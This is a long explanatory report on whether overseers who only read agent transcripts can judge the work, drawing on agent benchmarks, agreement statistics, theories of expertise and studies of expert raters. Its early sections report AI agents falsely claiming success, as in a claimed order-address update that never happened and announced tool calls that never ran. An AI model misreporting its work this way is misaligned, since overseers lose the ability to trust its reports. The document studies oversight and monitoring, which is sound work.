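# Can Overseers Who Only Read Transcripts Judge Practical Agentic Work?

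## What does an overseer see in a transcript, and how is its judgement scored?

Transcript-based oversight means judging an AI agent's work by reading a record of it, without testing the result. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a bank's systems, and a transcript is the stored record of one run. An overseer is the person or model whose verdict on the work others rely on. An LLM judge is a language model that gives a verdict after reading a record it has no means of checking. Developers use such verdicts to compare agents, monitor them at work and train new ones. How much the verdicts can be trusted depends first on what a transcript contains.

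### A return request in three records

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot do both. Davis prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both sums, $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange. A good agent quotes the sums, gets Davis's approval, and files the return with the refund to Davis's credit card.

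The conversation record of that run holds the messages between the agent and the customer. The action log holds the agent's tool calls and their outputs. The agent made some look-ups, then called the return function once with an order number, an item number and a payment method. The environment state is what exists after the run, here an order with the status "return requested".

| Record | What a reader can learn from it | What a reader cannot learn from it |
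|---|---|---|
| Conversation record | What Davis asked for and agreed to, and which sums the agent quoted | Whether the agent called any tool |
| Action log | Which order, item and card the agent entered, and what the shop's system answered | Whether Davis agreed, and whether anything changed afterwards |
| Environment state | Whether the return exists, on the right order and card | How it came about, and what the agent told Davis |

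"Transcript" can mean the conversation record, the action log or both. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as all messages, tool calls and reasoning, and separates it from the outcome. For example, an agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

In a failed run from *τ-Voice* (2026), a spoken version of the same kind of task, the agent needed to make four changes to the database but made only one. It updated the address in the customer's profile, then claimed to have updated the shipping addresses on the orders. This is a false success, in which the agent reports completion but the environment state shows failure. An overseer who read only the conversation would probably pass the run.

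Conversations can also make good work look bad. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in production, describes a real case in which a frustrated customer wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. The agent never stated a refund status and displayed an order from a different merchant. But the action log shows that the system for identifying orders had returned an empty result at every turn after the agent loaded its refund instructions. The only step those instructions allowed was to ask the customer to confirm the order, which the agent did.

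Checking only the final state can miss rule violations. Yao and colleagues score a run by whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the agent's messages contain the necessary information. They concede that a run can meet both conditions and still break the rules, for instance if the agent files the return before the customer has agreed. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which tests telephone agents for a fictional bank, gives its LLM judge the conversation, the tool calls and the returned database rows as one record. The judge can then apply a criterion such as "no change to the card before the caller has passed verification", which requires checking the conversation against the tool calls and database rows.

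Even an action log can fail to show whether a model tried to call a tool. In a customer-service run from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a model called Muse Glimmer 30B announced a look-up or a validation in seven consecutive replies, but no tool ran. Of its 1,452 customer-service conversations, 660 contain no tool call. The model may never have made the calls, or the software around it may have discarded calls that it sent on a separate channel. The transcript would look the same in either case.

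### Why people rely on readers

Testing every result would be safer but is often impossible. A script that checks a result works only for the task it was written for, and it cannot check an old run whose environment no longer exists, as Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out in *OSReward* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen. Human readers are slow. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours labelling 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes each. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes for a shop conversation from τ-bench and 30 for a data-science task. It also cites about two hours for a run on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, which is longer than the one hour or so an experienced engineer should need to make the repair.

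Runs are also getting longer. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attempt by an agent at a machine-learning research project. It produced almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 89% of them in work the main agent delegated to sub-agents. Someone reviewing such a run must know the subject and connect events hundreds of pages apart, and few people have both the knowledge and the time.

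There are also too many runs for people to read them all. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used an LLM judge to read 2,184 transcripts and find out why agents failed. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for people to review. At 20 minutes per run, reading ten million runs would take about 1,700 people a year. Developers also use verdicts in training, as rewards or to filter the examples the next model learns from. A wrong verdict then corrupts both the benchmark and the training data, as Rosset, Sharma and colleagues warn in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026).

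### Three causes of error

A refund case from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) can illustrate all the ways a reader goes wrong. The company's handbook requires Finance to approve a refund and record the approval in Jira, a task-tracking system. A user tells the agent that Finance approved the refund on a call that morning, that nobody has recorded it yet, and that the agent should confirm the refund to the customer. Jira has no record of the approval, so the agent must not confirm. Suppose the agent confirms the refund anyway and an overseer passes the run.

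The overseer may have lacked the evidence it needed. With only the conversation record, it has the user's word about the approval and cannot check Jira. A fuller record would help, as would a tool-using judge that can query the database before giving its verdict, but more intelligence or experience would not. Similarly, a judge that receives only the last few screenshots of a long run misses whatever appeared earlier, even if the stored file is complete.

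The overseer may instead have lacked the skill to recognise the evidence. The action log might include a Jira search with an empty result, which means nothing to a reader who does not know the rule in the handbook. The airline tasks in τ-bench pose a similar problem. The free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but the booking system accepts any number of paid bags that the agent enters, so a wrong number appears in the log with no sign that it is wrong.

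The remaining possibility is that the overseer saw the empty search and knew the rule, but gave the evidence the wrong weight because the user sounded sure and the agent's closing message was clear and polite. Sun and colleagues found that models judging computer use have a similar tendency to rely more on the agent's narrative than on what the screen shows.

These causes need different remedies, and experiments can separate them, at least roughly, while a count of errors cannot. If the same reader does better with a fuller record, evidence was missing. If an expert does better than a novice with the same record, the novice lacked skill. If a reader notes the decisive line but reaches the opposite verdict, the reader weighed the evidence badly.

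### Measuring agreement

Suppose that an LLM judge reads 100 runs, of which 60 succeeded. It passes 55 of the successes and 20 of the 40 failures.

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Judge fails the run | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right: (55 + 20) / 100, or 75%. Precision is the share of passed work that truly succeeded, which is 55 / 75, or 73%. Recall is the share of successful work that the judge passed, which is 55 / 60, or 92%. Some papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.81 here. A false positive is failed work that the judge passes, and the false positive rate is 20 / 40, or 50%. The false positive rate matters most for oversight, since this judge passes half of the failed work despite its respectable accuracy and excellent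 recall.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Its formula is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect if the judge handed out the same number of passes at random. The judge passes 75% of runs and 60% succeed, so the two would coincide on a pass in 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 of cases and on a fail in 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Pe is therefore 0.55, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.44. Chance level is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. For comparison, three people who independently labelled the same 100 agent runs for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) agreed in pairs 89% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.78. Krippendorff's alpha, which some studies report instead, is a relative of kappa for any number of raters.

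Some judges give a score instead of a pass or fail. The usual measure is then AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a judge can rank runs well and still pass too many of them if the pass threshold is too low.

### When one outcome is rare

A judge's precision depends on the share of runs that succeed, even when the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge described above scored a weaker agent that succeeds in 10 of 100 runs. If it still passed 92% of successes and half of failures, it would pass about 9 good runs and 45 bad ones, and its precision would fall from 73% to 17%.

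Raw agreement can overstate how closely two graders match. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) asked three models to find where specific functions and classes are defined in 16 Python code repositories, and collected 1,917 usable runs. A fixed rule counted an answer as grounded if every file, function and identifier in it appeared in a file that the agent had opened. An LLM judge read the question, the action log and the answer, and decided whether the log supported every claim. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

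The rule and the judge agreed in 77.6% of cases, barely more than expected by chance, because both rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%. Two raters who accepted answers at those rates without looking at the runs would both accept in 0.209 × 0.064 = 0.013 of cases and both reject in 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.740, giving 75.4% agreement. Results for single models show the same pattern. Under the default prompt, agreement exceeded 97% for the two larger models, whose answers both methods almost always rejected, and fell to 54% for the smallest, where the rule accepted about half.

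Elkoussy and Perez infer that the judge treats passing the rule's test as necessary but not sufficient, but their totals do not fit this. If the judge had accepted only answers that the rule also accepted, the two would have disagreed on 14.5% of runs, but they disagreed on 22.4%. The percentages imply that the judge accepted roughly 120 answers and the rule roughly 400, with only about 47 accepted by both. Neither the judge nor the rule provides ground truth. The rule accepts any refusal to answer, because a refusal contains nothing to check, and it accepts a wrong file if the agent happened to open that file.

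Kappa can also mislead when one outcome is very rare, because a handful of disagreements can push it to zero or below, as Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), one judge of coding agents reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on violations in reading files. It scored only −0.01 on damage to the environment and −0.02 on exhaustion of resources, both of which hardly ever occurred in some of the tasks. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) recommends corrected measures, among them PABAK, which is twice the raw agreement minus one. For the AgentLTL comparison, PABAK would be 0.55. But PABAK depends on raw agreement alone, so a judge can score well by always giving the common answer. In MM-ToolSandBox, a judge of the simulated users agreed with a human on 77% of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.14. The human had passed 90 of those runs, so a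 judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90%. Interpreting any of these figures requires the four counts in a table like the one above.

### What counts as the truth

Each of these measures compares the judge with a standard, the ground truth. Researchers use four kinds, and all of them can be wrong.

Automated tests run what the agent produced. On SWE-bench Verified, a repair succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others. Tests can reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, whose grader required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after the grading and tasks were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive setup.

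State checks compare the files or database after a run with a goal state, as τ-bench does. They are only as reliable as the script that runs them. *CUARewardBench* (2025) could have used the scripts from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, but used human annotators because it considered them more reliable. Sun and colleagues found that the best LLM judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' own checks on about a quarter of desktop verdicts, but this doesn't show whether the judges or the checks were wrong.

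Real-world outcomes, such as money arriving on Davis's card, come closest to what the customer cares about, but they take time to observe. Anthropic notes that a comparison on live users takes days or weeks, and that monitoring finds problems only after they have reached users.

Expert labels are the most common standard where no test exists, and they need the most care because the expert has often read the same record as the judge. Rosset and colleagues define a judge's quality as its agreement with a human judge. In OSReward, three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action of a run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. This removes careless mistakes, but the reviewers still can't determine a fact that no screenshot shows. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), by contrast, the six experts could open the environment when the screenshots were insufficient.

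Some labels are even less independent of the judge. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues advise in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that raters should ideally not see the judge's output. Counsel's annotators saw it because their task was to assess the judges' criticisms, and they reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged an error. Their labels can show how often a flag is right, but very little about the errors that no judge flagged. Agreement between two LLM judges is even weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake.

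In the example of 100 runs, suppose that 10 of the 20 failures the judge passed left no sign in the record, and that an expert who reads the same record also passes those 10 but is right about everything else. Scoring the judge's same verdicts against the database instead of the expert lowers its accuracy from 85% to 75%, raises its false positive rate from 33% to 50% and lowers its kappa from 0.63 to 0.44.

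## Does talking competently about a craft make someone able to judge it?

Talking about a craft, practising it and judging other people's work are different abilities, and an overseer who reads transcripts may only be able to talk about the craft. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have long studied how these abilities are related, mostly in people who ride bicycles, build lasers or fight fires. They disagree about how much someone needs to have practised a craft to judge it.

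### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), distinguished knowing a fact, such as that a bishop moves diagonally, from knowing how to do something, such as play chess. Ryle imagined a strong player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises and can recite them all, but still plays badly because he can't apply the maxims well.

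Ryle opposed what he called intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is just knowing the right facts about it. He argued that this view leads to an infinite regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out. Suppose that every action uses know-how, that know-how is knowledge of some proposition, and that using such knowledge means contemplating the proposition. Contemplating is itself an action, so it needs its own know-how, which means contemplating a second proposition, and so on. Because the sequence never ends, nobody could ever act.

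Stanley and Williamson (2001) defend intellectualism in *Knowing How*. They reply that only intentional actions use know-how, which excludes actions like digesting food. And people often use knowledge without contemplating it, as when they open a door by turning the knob. So if contemplating is an intentional action, using knowledge doesn't require it, and the regress never starts. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride a bicycle. She must also grasp this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly how a person thinks of an action when ready to perform it.

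Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, objects that someone could know that a certain way is a way to swim without knowing how to swim, and that appealing to a practical mode of presentation does not adequately solve this problem. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, offers as a counterexample the amnesia patient Henry M., who got better at tracing shapes in a mirror but could not remember having practised. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, reports that the dispute has since produced new theories on both sides.

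Both sides can accept the example of the weak chess player, because even if a skill consists of facts, a reader may learn those facts without grasping them in the practical mode. Ryle makes a claim more relevant to judging in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He says that a competent critic of embroidery must know how to sew, because the critic applies the same standards that guide the embroiderer. Stanley and Williamson, however, describe a ski instructor who knows how to do certain stunts but cannot perform them. If they are right, a critic could have the relevant knowledge without the physical ability.

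### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for the part of a skill that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that cyclists keep their balance by steering along a curve whose curvature, for a given angle of imbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that people can recognise one face among thousands without being able to say how. Recognising a face is a judgement, so judges also rely on tacit knowledge and may be unable to explain a correct verdict.

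In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists passed on the skill of building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded in building one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Twice, scientists described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

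In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows that a lead connects two parts, but not how long it is. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

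A reader judging the design from that diagram would have had the same difficulty as the builders. The evidence was missing, but an experienced builder would have known to ask about the lead. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only previous experience had made it possible to see why another laboratory's laser worked. Its success depended on a transformer's inductance, which people then considered insignificant.

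Some of the missing knowledge wasn't tacit. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling the truth but not the whole truth. Successful builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Yet a British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. The study can't show how much of the failure came from a lack of tacit knowledge and how much from secrecy or ignorance. The wider importance of tacit knowledge is also disputed. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) called the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot".

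### Interactional and contributory expertise

Collins then spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. Collins attended most of their conferences for about ten years from the mid-1990s and learned to discuss the physics fluently, but could not do the calculations, build the apparatus or help write the papers. Collins and Robert Evans called this interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work.

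Interactional expertise takes years of conversation. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) distinguishes it from what an outsider can learn by reading journals, because specialists ignore some published papers that look like all the others. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes one such paper, published in 1996 by Joseph Weber, who had claimed for years to have detected gravitational waves. Weber had lost so much credibility that when Collins asked around, he found nobody else who had read the paper. Yet it looked respectable enough to pass a preprint server's automatic screening almost twenty years later. Language models learn mostly from written text, so it is unclear whether their fluency in a field amounts to interactional expertise or only resembles it.

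Collins and Evans hold that people with interactional expertise can make sound technical judgements. Managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies they do not work on themselves, and peer reviewers have rarely practised the methods they review. Even gravitational-wave physicists each master only one or two narrow specialties and understand the rest through conversation. Collins goes further with what he calls a bold conjecture that someone who had been blind and used a wheelchair from birth could, in principle, understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just by talking at length with players.

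### The imitation game

Collins tested his own expertise with a version of the parlour game that inspired the Turing test. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, none of them mathematical. Collins and another physicist in the field answered them, and an intermediary hid their identities. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to tell which were by Collins. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

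Even specialists could not tell the talker from the practitioner by reading their answers. For overseers, this means that a convincing account of a piece of work is weak evidence that its author can do the work. But the game involved only one talker and seven questions, and the ban on mathematics removed an obvious way to expose Collins. Nobody asked Collins to judge an experiment, either. The answers showed that Collins understood what physicists say about detectors, but not that Collins could tell from a detector's output whether it was working.

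A second game, in 2015, came closer to testing judgement because Collins also marked the answers. Nine people answered eight new questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32.

| Markers | Score for gravitational-wave physicists | Score for other physicists | Score for social scientists | Score for Collins |
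|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |

Collins separated the specialists from the other physicists and social scientists about as clearly as the specialists did. Social scientists who didn't know the field gave everyone nearly the same score. General training in physics didn't help much either. An optical physicist and a particle physicist who marked the answers later gave the specialists an average of 22 points and everyone else, including Collins, an average of 18.

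Collins also wrongly marked down physicists' answers to a question about why a future detector might be built underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that seismic waves in the ground were the more serious problem. Collins had the better answers on the page but judged them using outdated knowledge, and it took many inquiries to discover this.

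### Does judging require doing?

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known argument that it does. The skills needed to do something well, it argues, are often the same skills needed to recognise when oneself or anyone else has done it well. For example, someone who cannot write a grammatical sentence will also struggle to recognise one.

In one study, 84 students at Cornell University took a grammar test with 20 questions. A few weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and 19 in the top quarter each graded five other students' tests. The grades given by the top students had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. On average, the top students misjudged each test by about 1.8 questions and the bottom students by about 3.5. The bottom students also did not lower their opinion of their own performance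 after seeing better answers.

Most critics have focused on Kruger and Dunning's more famous finding, that the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. Across their studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Part of this pattern is a statistical effect. Suppose every student guesses the 65th percentile, whatever their score. The bottom quarter, at about the 12th percentile, will overestimate by 53 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, will underestimate by 23. The results look like Kruger and Dunning's, even though all these students have equally little insight into their own ability.

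Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that a purely statistical effect would make the errors at the top and bottom about equal. But in the example the errors are unequal only because everyone's guess is above average, a combination that Krueger and Mueller described in 2002. The essay *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes the related criticism that comparing students' scores with the gap between their guesses and their scores counts the scores twice, which creates a correlation even in random data. In 2006, Burson, Larrick and Klayman found that on hard tasks the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst did.

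These criticisms don't affect the grading study, which measured how well students judged other people. Its weakness is that its grammar test measured judgement rather than the ability to write. Students decided whether an underlined phrase was correct and, if not, which of four alternatives should replace it, but they never wrote a sentence. Similarly, students in the humour study rated jokes but never wrote any. The results show that people who judge badly in one setting also judge badly in a similar one, but not that someone who can't do the work can't judge it.

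In many cases, people seem able to judge work they cannot do themselves. Samuel Johnson remarked that you may scold a carpenter for a bad table even if you cannot make one. Arrigo Sacchi never played professional football but coached AC Milan to two European Cups. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a test in which people look for a word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few can quickly find the answer, "sky", but everyone recognises it as correct.

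All these judges could check the result. Johnson's customer has the table and can lean on it, Sacchi saw the team win or lose, and anyone can try "sky" with the three words. Someone who had only the carpenter's description of the work would need to know far more about joinery to find the fault.

People may fail to make even an easy check. In a puzzle that Kahneman and Klein discuss, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, which would make the total $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. About half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. They had all the information they needed to catch the mistake by adding the two prices, but they didn't check.

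Collins and Evans's managers and reviewers are a harder case, because they often judge work from reports. Collins observed that committees making technical decisions don't do calculations or experiments themselves and at best discuss the overall results. Their judgement can be sound only if the reports are, and it also depends on knowing whom to take seriously. When physicists detected gravitational waves in September 2015, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days but roughly knew only 20 of the 45 senders. He could follow the discussion but often couldn't tell how much weight to give a contribution.

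### Regular cues and feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein studied skilled decisions by firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must provide cues that reliably go together with particular outcomes, and the judge must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

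Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who predict the prices of individual shares fail the first condition, because the available information contains almost no reliable cues. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to confirm it. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so his examinations made the predictions come true.

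Someone who reads records but never learns the outcome fails the second condition. The first condition may hold, because some failures leave a reliable sign in the log. But without feedback the reader cannot find out which signs matter, and reading more records may make them faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Agreement with colleagues is a poor substitute, because the reader learns to predict what the colleagues will think. The reader may even seem to be doing well if nobody re-examines the work they pass or tries out the work they reject.

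Overseers can feel confident even when they cannot judge the work. Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence often depends on whether their information is consistent, rather than on whether it is good, so redundant and flimsy evidence makes them too confident. An agent's final message that repeats its earlier claims could have this effect on an overseer. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he understood each one, even though statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity.

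The need for feedback also helps explain why doing a craft so often improves judgement. Programmers find out quickly when their code doesn't run, and can use what they learn to judge other people's code. But a coach can learn from matches without playing in them, and a reviewer could learn from the outcomes of the runs they have judged. On this view, a judge must have learned how the visible signs relate to results, but doesn't have to have learned it by practising the craft.

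Skill in one kind of judgement may not carry over to another, even within a profession. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors who are good with hard data, such as money owed by customers, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, a programmer who is good at finding bugs may not notice when an agent claims to have run a test it never ran.

### Miller's pyramid

Medical schools have to decide whether someone who talks well about medicine can also practise it. In 1990, the medical educator George Miller proposed a four-level pyramid for assessing clinical skill, from "knows" at the base to "does" at the top.

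| Level | What the assessment shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The candidate remembers the facts | A written test on the symptoms of a disease |
| Knows how | The candidate can explain how to use the facts | A question about how to investigate a patient's chest pain |
| Shows how | The candidate can perform under test conditions | An examination of an actor who plays a patient |
| Does | The doctor performs well in daily practice | An assessment of the doctor's work with real patients |

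Miller's "knows how" requires less than Ryle's. A candidate can meet Miller's standard by correctly explaining how to examine a patient, while Ryle's requires being able to do the examination well. Collins's written answers were evidence of "knows" and "knows how" in Miller's sense. The laboratories that copied the TEA laser had to meet a higher standard, because they succeeded only if the laser worked.

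Judging is also a skill, so the same levels apply to it. A reviewer may know the standards for good work, explain how to apply them and do well on practice cases, yet still misjudge real work. Assessing a reviewer at the "does" level means comparing their everyday verdicts with what happened, which is much harder than asking them to explain their reasoning.

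## How well do experts and lay people judge recorded human work?

For some kinds of human work, researchers have compared what reviewers concluded from a recording with what happened. In basketball, they know whether each shot went in, and in surgery, they can count the patients who had complications. In general medicine, they have sent actors posing as patients to doctors and compared the actors' reports with the doctors' notes.

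### Players and watchers predict free throws

*Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) tested whether basketball players judge a shot better than people who watch the game. The researchers recruited ten players from Italy's professional league, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Everyone saw films of one professional taking 12 free throws, six of which went in. The researchers stopped each film at ten points, from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds after the start. The ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds. After each clip, the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

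| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The first two columns come from Aglioti and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from them. The players gave significantly more correct answers than either other group. The watchers had an average of 17 years' experience with basketball and still watched it for about eight hours a week, yet they did hardly better than the students. They also gave more wrong answers than the students, though with ten people in each group this difference was just short of statistically significant.

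The players' advantage was greatest while the ball was still in the shooter's hand. At release, Aglioti and colleagues found only one difference in posture between hits and misses, the angle of the little finger. In a second experiment, they stimulated viewers' brains with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly a muscle of the little finger responded. In players, the response was stronger for shots that were about to miss, but only at the moment of release. The watchers couldn't read the shooter's body, though they seemed just as confident as the players that they could.

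All the watchers had presumably seen thousands of free throws go in or miss, so they had plenty of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. The result suggests, then, that practising a skill can teach something that watching with feedback does not. But the comparison doesn't fully separate doing from watching, because the coaches were former players who had stopped about nine years earlier on average. The watchers were also older than the players, and the professionals may have been unusually good at reading movement before they trained.

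*The effects of sport expertise and shot results* reports that Uchida and Mizuguchi later also found that experienced players predicted free throws better than chance. But according to *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, several studies found that players had an advantage only on shots that went in. In one, players were worse than novices at predicting their own misses. This would happen if players expected shots to go in, since someone who always answers "in" is right about every hit and wrong about every miss. Such a bias can't explain much of the result in Aglioti and colleagues' study, where half of the shots missed. Even if all the players' wrong answers were about misses, they would have called only about 8% of the misses "in".

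The differences between the groups also shrank as the clips got longer. In the two longest clips the ball was close to the basket, and the watchers and novices made almost no errors. Playing experience mainly helped people to infer a result before it appeared on the screen.

### Surgeons rate their colleagues

For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit one video of a typical gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for weight loss. At least ten other surgeons rated each operator's technical skill from 1 to 5 without knowing who the operator was. Average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in an audited registry, adjusting for how ill the patients had been.

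| Result | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Patients who needed another operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Patients readmitted to hospital | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Patients who died | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

This is a strong relationship for ratings based on a single video, especially one the surgeon had chosen. However, each quarter contained only about five surgeons. The ratings also predicted a surgeon's average patient outcomes, which is much easier than predicting the outcome of one operation. Even among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons, 85.5% had no complication, so a reviewer who predicted a complication for each of them would usually have been wrong.

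A similar comparison in Illinois covered 17 surgeons who removed part of the colon. Complications followed 20.6% of operations by the lowest-rated surgeons and 15.5% by the highest-rated. The ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation in surgeons' complication rates.

Woods, Liberman and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes*, found only seven studies that compared video ratings with patients' results, including those from Michigan and Illinois. They pooled six of the studies and estimated that patients of highly rated surgeons had 0.37 times the odds of a complication (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). These patients had significantly fewer repeat operations, haemorrhages and obstructions, but the differences in deaths, infections, leaks and readmissions were not significant.

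In three of the seven studies, reviewers rated the operation on a particular patient and researchers then checked that patient's result, which is closer to what an overseer of agents does. These studies covered 61 operations for stomach cancer, 46 on the prostate and 133 on the pancreas, and each found that rated skill was related to the result. But they were small. One surgeon did all the prostate operations and three did the stomach operations, and in both studies a single reviewer did all the ratings.

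Highly rated surgeons also had fewer medical complications, a category that includes pneumonia and heart attacks. Surgical technique alone seems unlikely to explain this, and part of the relationship may come from other differences, such as how often the surgeons operate. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) covers 25 surgeons performing an operation that removes part of the stomach and is technically easier than a bypass. Top-rated surgeons did about 224 of these operations a year and bottom-rated surgeons about 73. The surgeons' ratings had no significant correlation with their overall complication rates, although top-rated surgeons had fewer haemorrhages (0.85% against 1.27%) and repeat operations (0.24% against 0.92%).

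Ratings for one operation may not predict results in another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared ratings of 20 surgeons' gastric bypass videos with the same surgeons' complication rates in sleeve gastrectomy. The rates were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. In Illinois, by contrast, surgeons with high ratings for colon surgery had fewer complications across all their operations, though more than a third of those operations were also colon surgery.

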